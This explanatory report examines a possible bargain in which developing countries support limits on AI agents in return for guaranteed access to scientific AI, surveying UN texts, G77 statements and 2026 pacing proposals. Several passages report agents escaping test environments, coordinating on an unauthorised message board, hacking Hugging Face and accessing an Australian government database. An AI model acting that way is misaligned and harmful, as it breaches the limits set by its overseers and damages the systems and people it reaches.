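# Developing countries' demands for AI benefit-sharing, and access to scientific AI in exchange for limits on AI agents

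## What is the proposed bargain, and why is it being discussed?

In the second half of 2026, governments and AI companies began discussing whether to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Developing countries (here, the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) build very few of those systems. At the United Nations, their diplomats have mostly asked for money, skills, computing power and a say in the rules.

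Under one possible bargain, developing countries would back limits on building more capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In return, they would get guaranteed access to scientific AI that stays legal under the limits, such as programs that read X-rays, predict how proteins fold or forecast rain.

Developing countries could back a limit on AI agents by voting for it at the UN, signing a treaty, or refusing to host data centres for companies trying to evade it. The access they get in return would need a legal basis. A clause known as the scientific-AI exemption would provide one by keeping non-agentic scientific AI lawful and available while the development of agents is limited. Someone would also have to supply the models, computers and training, because a health ministry without computers can't run a model even if it has permission to use it.

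No government appears to have formally proposed this exchange. It is an idea to test against what states have said and done, rather than a demand from developing countries, which have no single position on AI.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps with little supervision. For example, a system acts as an agent when it opens a faulty program's files, edits them, runs the tests and keeps trying until they pass, but not when it only explains how to fix the program. Some agents run on frontier models, but people can also build a weak agent on an old model or use a frontier model just to answer one question.

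Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) and run the model with enough compute. Its developer cannot recall it after release. Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits, such as donating chips or setting up joint research programmes.

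The term "scientific AI" is much less precise. It can mean a task-specific system or something broader like Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions.

### What a pause would cost

The exemption responds to the objection that a pause would delay any new drugs, better diagnoses and faster growth that AI would bring. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a slowdown but argues this point as strongly as most opponents would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

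The arithmetic is simple. Suppose AI-aided research would produce a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a pause puts it off by two years. Then 200,000 people die who would have lived, and nothing that happens later makes up for it. Lost growth also carries forward. Suppose an economy would grow at 6% a year with AI and 3% without. If the faster growth starts two years late, the economy is about 5.6% smaller in every later year than it would have been. (These figures are invented. Real ones would depend on how much AI actually contributes, which nobody knows well.)

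The objection to delay is said to weigh most in poor countries. More people there die from causes that earlier diagnosis or cheaper drugs would prevent, there are fewer doctors to do work that a machine might do, and a lost year of growth does more harm to a family near subsistence. But this argument infers the harm of delay from need, and it assumes that the products would have reached these countries. If they would not have, the countries lose nothing by the delay.

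People who favour slowing down usually reply that rushing could do more harm than waiting. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. On that view, delay makes it more likely that the benefits arrive at all. Anyone who accepts this still has to weigh definite losses now against possible ones later, and a government with malaria patients to treat may weigh them differently from a Californian company.

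The scientific-AI exemption is meant to avoid some of that weighing. It would stop or slow the kind of AI that seems most dangerous but let AI that finds drugs and forecasts harvests continue, so fewer people would die because of the pause. This works only to the extent that the benefits come from systems that are not agents. If running a drug discovery programme requires an agent, the exemption protects much less.

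How much the objection matters also depends on how strict the limit is. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand for a complete stop to frontier AI development. The proposals that governments and company heads have endorsed are much milder.

### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Amodei proposed it in September 2026. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He believes this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

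The other was an incident in July, described in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

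His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

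In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit is the most concrete. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Some critics think this is too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers even what Anthropic presents to the industry as best practice "woefully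 inadequate".

Other heads of AI companies partly backed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said they supported it, but according to Stokel-Walker (2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), none of the three helped work out the details.

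Agents prompted much of this plan, but its three steps cover frontier models in general, and neither the steps nor the five headings treat scientific systems separately. The speed limit comes closest to a limit on agents, because a model that helps to build its successor does so largely by writing and running code over many steps. But it governs what a company does with a new model in its own laboratory for a few weeks or months, so a company could comply and still build a more capable agent. The plan names no role for developing countries. Amodei's partner for global coordination is China, and he wants the United States to maintain export controls while that coordination takes place.

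### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the model. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

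Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed the call at launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Most were European, including the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, but leaders from Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and two Gulf states also signed. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only African signatories, and no leader from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed. The United States and China did not sign. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

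The Call does not mention agents. Its signatories do cite systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which is how agents behave, but the remedies apply to every frontier model, with no exemption for science. The leaders come closest to discussing access when they ask for oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and for every region to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". "Scientific capacity" probably means the ability to test models and judge the results, since it is listed with expertise and evaluation, though it could be read as a promise of scientific AI.

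### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced a longer declaration. People often shorten its name to the Paris Call for AI Security; the official title is that of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three groups of commitments:

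- Policymakers, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish those findings that are not sensitive.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- All parties will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

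Sources differ on the number of signatories. Government.nl lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sierra Leone is the only developing country on that list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

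Agents get slightly more attention here. The framework is to cover "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", as well as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But naming a risk does not limit what anyone may build, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, while Bengio's organisation, LawZero, supports it.

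The Paris Call doesn't include a science exemption either, and it has little need for one because it contains no ban. But its signatories want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models for research while dealing with people who remove the safeguards. They also hope to make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions.

### The parties

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, which leaves roughly 5% for all other countries.

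The US and China disagree about what international bodies should do. The Center on International Cooperation reports that when the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position. The two governments have made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Neither signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

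A few companies decide what to train and when to release it, and they are no more united than the states. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, supports pacing, but Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta did not sign the declaration in Paris.

Some rich countries also depend on others for frontier models. At the G7 summit in June 2026, after the United States had imposed new export controls, European leaders asked it to share access to the latest models (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). Since even US allies have to ask for access, poorer countries have reason to want theirs guaranteed.

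Developing countries cannot slow frontier AI development themselves. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to do so lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". But developing countries do have votes in the General Assembly, sites for data centres, and customers. allAfrica reports that Macron argued in his Bridgetown message that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to reach markets. Such a rule is more effective when more markets apply it.

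Parts of the bargain already appear in these governments' statements. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of 11 governments in September 2026. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and Pakistan said it took the calls for pacing seriously but warned against gatekeeping. In that summary, none of the 11 offered to support limits on agents in return for scientific AI. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call restricts the development of agents as such, so a government that wanted to make this offer would not find the limit in either.

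## What do developing countries ask for when AI is discussed at the UN?

Developing countries told the UN what they wanted from AI two years before company heads began to talk about pacing. They ask mainly for the money, technology, trained people and working institutions to build and govern AI themselves, and for a part in making the rules. Richer governments have agreed to much of this in principle but accepted almost none of it as an obligation. The main UN texts and developing countries' joint statements contain no offer to limit AI agents in return.

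### What the General Assembly has agreed

All these texts use the phrase "capacity building", meaning support for the skills, institutions, data and infrastructure that a country needs to use, make and govern AI. In 2024, China led the negotiation of a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, in which member states resolved to bridge the AI divide between countries. They encouraged developed countries, and developing ones with the means, to share knowledge, train staff, give technical help and set up joint research laboratories. The demands included making AI from the start, since member states also wrote that all states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using it.

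The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. States could support it easily because it committed them to very little. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states, and this one mostly "encourages" and "calls upon". It mentions technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a model can set the price or refuse. The firmest instruction went to the UN Secretary-General, who had to report on developing countries' difficulties without extra funding for the work.

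China had its own interests in the text. One paragraph calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to criticise a US plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Countries with no AI companies to invest in gain much less from that paragraph than China does.

In September 2024 governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a broader agreement on digital policy. They accepted that fair participation in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", and committed to develop and maintain open AI models by 2030. The chapter on AI, which appears in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is more specific about compute than the Chinese resolution.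 In it, governments said they would promote cooperation on affordable compute and build skills in high-performance computing in developing countries.

Governments were much more careful about money in the Global Digital Compact. They stressed investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy" and asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", taking into account an earlier proposal for a Global Fund on AI. The Secretary-General reported back in 2025. The Compact uses stronger language than the resolution, since governments "commit" to things, but a government that does nothing faces no penalty. Governments will review progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

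A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, had more practical effect because it created two institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days. Both have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two Panel members may share a nationality or an employer. The Dialogue's seven themes include capacity gaps, access to AI applications and open models.

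States gave neither the Panel nor the Dialogue any power over them. The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger or a shortage but can't tell governments what to do about it. The secretariat has to work within existing resources, and delegates from poor countries depend on donations for their travel. *UN AI Governance*, a guide by the advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital, notes that the Dialogue will produce no binding outputs. Its co-chairs write a summary each year, but governments don't negotiate the wording, which reduces the summary's political weight.

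The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by consensus, but governments did not all agree on the Panel's membership. In February 2026, 117 voted for the 40 proposed members, two voted against and two abstained, according to *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

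All three General Assembly texts exclude military AI, so a bargain negotiated under them would not limit military agents.

### BRICS, the African Union and New Delhi

Developing countries have made similar requests in forums where they set more of the agenda. The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted global rules that centre on the UN and meet the needs of the Global South, including capacity building. The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on "democratization, inclusivity, and access", according to GNI, a human rights network, and CCG, a Delhi research centre.

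The African Union's AI strategy, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024, is largely a plan for what African governments should do themselves. It therefore discusses at length the use of AI in farming, health care and education, as well as skills, data and infrastructure. A diplomat speaking to other governments has more reason to concentrate on what those governments could supply.

None of this creates legal duties for richer states either. The BRICS text is a political statement, the African Union's strategy is a policy framework for its own members, and the New Delhi summit produced a voluntary declaration.

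### The G77 and China in Geneva

The best single source for what developing countries want is Uruguay's speech for the Group of 77 and China at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Group of 77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, with China alongside it. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, with more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a report by the civil society project CADE.

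The Group of 77 (2026) said AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". That means judging AI policy first by whether it raises incomes and improves services in poor countries, and then by whether it makes the most advanced systems safer. The group expects AI to help with public services, schools, health systems, farm productivity and adaptation to climate change. But it said these benefits "will not materialize automatically" and depend on whether developing countries have infrastructure, capacities, financing, technology and policy space, the UN's term for a government's freedom to choose its own laws and industrial strategy.

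The group then named four priorities:

1. Make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation. It should go beyond one-off training and strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations, with technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure as part of the work.
2. Put the voluntary financing options for capacity building into operation.
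3. Use the Global Dialogue to turn policy discussion into partnerships, technical cooperation and shared expertise.
4. Make the UN's work on AI more coherent, so that the Panel supplies evidence, member states give political direction and UN agencies provide practical support.

These requests are modest for a bloc with a majority in the General Assembly. The last two concern how the UN organises itself and would cost rich countries little. The second is for money, but only as voluntary contributions. The first is the most demanding because a university department or a regulator needs staff and a budget every year, unlike a training course, which is temporary.

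Figures that UN officials presented at the same meeting help explain why the group wants more than courses and coordination. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a senior UNESCO official counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of them involved more than one body. She said tools (508) and research products (498) dominated the portfolio, while training and reporting on outcomes remained "comparatively limited".

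The group said little about danger in its speech. It called safety, transparency, accountability and human oversight essential, and it mentioned bias and discrimination. But it used the word "risks" only once, as a verb, when it warned that without sustained investment AI "risks reinforcing existing inequalities". It did not mention frontier models, agents or loss of control.

### The five kinds of demand

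The group had already spoken about the Dialogue twice, at preparatory consultations in New York. Its January statement was general, but in April it was commenting on a draft programme and could say exactly what was missing. The South Centre also spoke in Geneva. It represents fewer countries than the G77 and can be blunter, as its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) shows. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence that the Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified afterwards.

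The requests in these texts fall into five kinds.

| Kind of demand | Group of 77, January and April 2026 | Group of 77, July 2026 | South Centre, July 2026 | Co-Chairs' areas of convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills and institutions | In both statements | The first of four priorities | One of seven actions, and stressed again afterwards | In two of the four areas |
| Finance | "Adequate financing" in January; the Global Fund by name in April | One of four priorities, on a voluntary basis | One of seven actions; wants the Global Fund | "Sustained investment" |
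| Compute and technology transfer | Transfer from developed countries in January; effects of sanctions in April | Part of the first priority | Compulsory transfer; open-source AI | "Access to relevant technologies and resources" |
| A voice in the rules | Travel support, speaking time, a central role for the UN | The UN as the main forum | A part in standards, safety approaches and evaluation | Cooperation, with the UN as convener |
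| Health and agriculture | Health in January; both in April | One sentence on AI's benefits | No mention | No mention |

**Skills and institutions** get the most weight, and everyone in Geneva could agree on them. The Co-Chairs wrote that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone". The South Centre said more sharply that giving a country AI that it lacks the skills and equipment to use "does not amount to inclusion". A hospital with a free licence for a program that reads X-rays also needs digital scanners, a reliable power supply, staff who notice when the program is wrong, and a regulator that has tested it on local patients.

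**Finance** appears in every statement, but the requests have produced little so far. In January the Group of 77 (2026) said that discussions of AI governance must come with adequate financing, and it welcomed the Secretary-General's report on voluntary options. The organisers then proposed four themes for the Dialogue, listed on the UN website, and none was finance. In April the Group of 77 (2026) complained that financing needed more attention and that the Global Fund "appears to be absent" from the programme. By July the group no longer mentioned the fund by name, though the South Centre did. The Co-Chairs then wrote of "sustained investment" without saying who should invest.

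Governments have disagreed most clearly about **compute and technology transfer**. In 2024 they accepted transfer on mutually agreed terms. The South Centre now says that knowledge sharing and technology transfer "should be mandated", which would take away the owner's right to refuse. The G77 has not asked for mandatory transfer. In January it asked for transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries", but in July it dropped that phrase and put technology transfer alongside cooperation among developing countries. It also listed computing capacity among the gaps to close, but didn't specify how much was needed or who should supply it.

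In its April statement, the group made a more pointed request, that the Dialogue consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to develop AI and benefit from it. The term usually means sanctions and trade restrictions that one country imposes without UN approval. It probably covers American export controls on chips, though the group didn't say so. The group did not repeat the request in July.

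Data is one resource that developing countries could withhold. The South Centre wants governments to treat the national data that companies use to train AI as a sovereign resource, and to share equitably in the gains. In his paper, Danish asks the Scientific Panel to estimate how much economic value AI companies extract from the Global South in this way. These texts contain no such estimate, so it's hard to say how much bargaining power the data gives developing countries. The G77 said only that it saw merit in exploring "Data for Development".

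The group's requests in April for **a voice in the rules** were practical. Many of its delegations are small, so it asked the organisers not to hold sessions at the same time. It also asked for interpretation, more time for ministers to speak, and news of the travel support that the 2025 resolution had encouraged donors to provide. A country that can't send anyone to Geneva, or sends one diplomat who must choose between two sessions, has a right to take part but can't fully use it.

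Developing countries' larger request is for influence over the content of AI rules. American and Chinese dominance in chips and computing leaves other countries less able to shape standards and governance arrangements, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The South Centre wants developing countries to have a substantive role in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. Developing countries continued to call for a larger role at the General Assembly in September, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). If rich countries drafted a scientific-AI exemption among themselves, they would be ignoring this demand, however generous the exemption was.

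**Applications in health and agriculture** get the least weight. In April the G77 asked for "practical discussions on AI solutions for development" and named farming, schooling and health care as examples. This is the closest it has come to asking for the products that a scientific-AI exemption would protect. In July it mentioned such applications only in a sentence about what AI could do. Health and farming don't appear in the South Centre's seven actions or the Co-Chairs' areas of convergence.

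In these statements, governments want AI capacity because it can improve health and raise crop yields, so diplomats don't need to ask for those benefits separately. What they ask for also depends on the forum. A UN commission on science and technology for development chose AI's effect on science and innovation as its priority theme for 2025–2026, and Algeria, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Indonesia and Peru were among the governments that contributed. The Secretary-General's resulting report, *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2026), describes how AI can speed up drug discovery, sharpen diagnosis and improve climate forecasts, but even this report mostly advises developing countries on how to do more research of their own.

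### Access to AI and the capacity to shape it

In the July speech, the G77 said that the next AI divide will increasingly concern "the capacity to shape technology", which it explained as the ability to develop AI, govern it, adapt it to national conditions and make it serve sustainable development. This passage about what comes after access is the most important part of the speech for the proposed bargain.

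How well a guarantee of access to scientific AI meets this demand depends on what suppliers provide. If a foreign company lets a health ministry send chest X-rays to its servers for diagnosis, the ministry can use the system but cannot inspect it, retrain it on local patients' data or keep it running if the company withdraws. If the company instead hands over the model's parameters, and donors pay for computers and a team at the national university, local researchers can adapt the model to the diseases they see. Both arrangements count as access to permitted scientific AI, but only the second gives the country much capacity to shape it.

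Some demands go beyond science. Danish wants the Panel to examine how access to AI systems is changing, "particularly frontier models". The South Centre wants open-source AI so that countries can build local applications and avoid depending on a single supplier. The 2024 Compact also promotes open models. These requests could conflict with a limit on agents, because someone who downloads a capable general-purpose model can build an agent on it. A government might accept scientific systems alongside open general-purpose models but refuse them as a substitute.

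Developing countries also ask for policy space, meaning the freedom to set their own policies. The G77 wants full respect for "national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and policy space", and the South Centre wants rules that are interoperable but not uniform, so that each country can experiment. A worldwide limit on agents would have to be fairly uniform, since a developer could otherwise move to the country with the weakest version. Governments do accept uniform rules when they see enough benefit, but accepting this limit would mean giving up some of the policy space that developing countries have asked to keep.

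### Whether anyone offers restraint in return

The three General Assembly texts and the three G77 statements contain no promise to support limits on agents, even in return for finance or technology, and no request to exempt scientific AI. Member states recognised in 2024 that badly designed or malicious AI could pose risks, and they supported human oversight in the Compact. They agreed to encourage good practice but set no limits on what anyone may build.

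The Group of 77 came closest to proposing an exchange late in the July speech. After calling transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards essential, it added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. This links outside help to better regulation at home. A government could say, for example, that it will require audits of AI used in public hospitals once somebody has trained the auditors, though such audits would not slow the development of agents in California or Beijing. But the group's argument was about what poor countries are able to do, and the group did not threaten to withhold its support for the principles if the help failed to arrive.

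Others at the Dialogue came closer to discussing agents and limits. The European Union asked for AI governance that prepares institutions for agentic AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. Civil society groups wanted the Co-Chairs to include red lines in their summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists proposed bans, including on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of these bans appears in the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence.

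*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the think tank NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposes a roadmap that would combine a common framework for evaluating frontier models with more equitable access to AI's rewards. The roadmap would not require any government to give up building anything in order to receive its share.

The G77's silence in July is weak evidence that its members would refuse the bargain. Its statements, made jointly with China, require agreement among more than 130 governments, so they tend to leave out points on which members disagree. The group also spoke two months before Amodei's call for pacing and the appeal by Finland and Norway, when a limit on frontier AI was hardly on the diplomatic agenda. By late September, some members had begun to respond individually. Jahangir and Hendrix reported that Pakistan cautiously supported pacing,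 which went further than any of the group's joint statements.

Governments will soon have a better occasion to discuss an exchange. The 2025 resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult member states to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. Governments will negotiate these understandings, which they did not do with the summary from Geneva, and the result will feed into the review of the Compact. The co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

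## Why do many governments distrust limits on frontier AI, and where do they differ?

Many governments in developing countries suspect that limits on frontier AI would protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Few deny that the technology is dangerous. In the UN debates of September 2026, several said they wanted international rules, but they did not trust the people likely to write them.

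### How limits could protect those already ahead

The suspicion rests on an argument in four parts:

1. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, have most of the capability.
2. A freeze would keep everyone in their present order.
3. Safety rules cost a large developer proportionally less than a small one.
4. Those who set the pace also hold the technology, so they can set it to suit themselves.

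Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, warned the UN Security Council on 23 September that inequalities would grow if a small group controlled the pace of AI and restrictions kept everyone else behind. Safety policy could then become a means of "technological exclusion", he said, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

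A few companies and countries clearly dominate AI. American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), by the Forum and the Global South Alliance. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). These figures measure different things, but both suggest that computing capacity is concentrated.

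Whether a freeze would preserve the ranking depends on what governments freeze. Suppose that a leading developer's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a follower's scores 20, and both scores would double every year without limits. (The numbers are invented.) After two years, the developers would stand as follows:

| Kind of limit | Leader | Follower | Distance between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
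| No limit | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Speed limit of 50% growth a year | 225 | 45 | 180 |
| Ceiling at 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ban on all new training | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Only the ban freezes both developers at their current capabilities. Under a ceiling, the follower nearly catches up. Under a speed limit, the leader remains five times as capable as the follower, the same gap as with no limit. But the comparison assumes that both developers improve at the same rate. Without a limit, recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent, would help the leader pull away. So a country that fears falling further behind has some reason to support a speed limit.

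But catching up under a ceiling takes chips, money and engineers, and most developing countries have no developer near the frontier. For them, the ranking matters mainly because it determines who they have to buy from and on what terms. A ceiling that lets a second-tier French or Indian company catch up might give these countries more suppliers to choose from, but they would still be buying AI rather than supplying it.

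Compliance costs are a more ordinary problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI when he briefed the Security Council. If a licence required $20 million of testing, it would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 40% of the budget of a national laboratory with $50 million. Governments can avoid much of this problem by requiring licences only above a threshold of capability. A laboratory in Nairobi would then pay nothing until it built a frontier model. But it would face the cost just as it was catching up, so someone would need to provide cheap public testing by then.

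Another question is who sets the pace. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all briefed the Council alongside Bengio, and under Amodei's plan, companies would agree on limits among themselves. The day before the briefing, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had complained that a few technology companies were ignoring the UN and its scientific panel while pursuing a race without "ethical boundaries", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

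If a company would benefit from a rule, that is a good reason to check the rule, but the company's warning may still be true. Bengio, who runs no frontier company, gives a similar warning. Companies also have less room to bend a limit that states have negotiated and outsiders can verify. Companies' self-interest is therefore a strong argument against letting them set their own pace, but a much weaker one against a treaty.

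Access to AI can also entrench the leaders in the field, which is a problem for the proposed bargain. The UN's scientific panel observed that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that a country may even build its own data centre, through its own firms, and still run it on Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If technology companies contribute computing time and training courses to a global AI fund, McNeil argues, they gain customers who find it hard to leave. This objection applies equally to scientific AI that the same companies supply under an exemption.

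### The reply that uncontrolled AI would harm every country

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call the briefing. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio told the members that none of them could contain the threat alone. He warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power, as summarised in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Developing countries also complain about the concentration of power.

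On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. This was fresh evidence that AI agents can do harm across borders, since Australia had no part in building the agent. A health ministry in a poorer country, with fewer security staff, would probably be easier to break into and slower to notice.

Dar accepted this reasoning but drew a different conclusion. He said that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", so a handful of companies or governments could not be left to decide how to manage them. A shared danger gives a country a reason to want limits, but it doesn't settle who should write them or who should pay. A country would benefit from slower frontier AI development even if it had given nothing up. Dunya News reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, compared AI with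 climate change for a similar reason, arguing that developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

The reply also persuades only those who think the danger is serious, and the speakers in New York disagreed about that. Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company the agents had attacked in July, warned the Council against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. What worried him most was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the one between a few countries and the rest of the world. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he wanted more open-source AI. (Hugging Face makes its living from open models, so Delangue has an interest here as well.)

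Some limits give the leaders in AI little advantage. Amodei suggested to the Council that states begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. No poor country's growth depends on doing that. A limit on agents is a harder case, because agents also write software, run businesses and do research.

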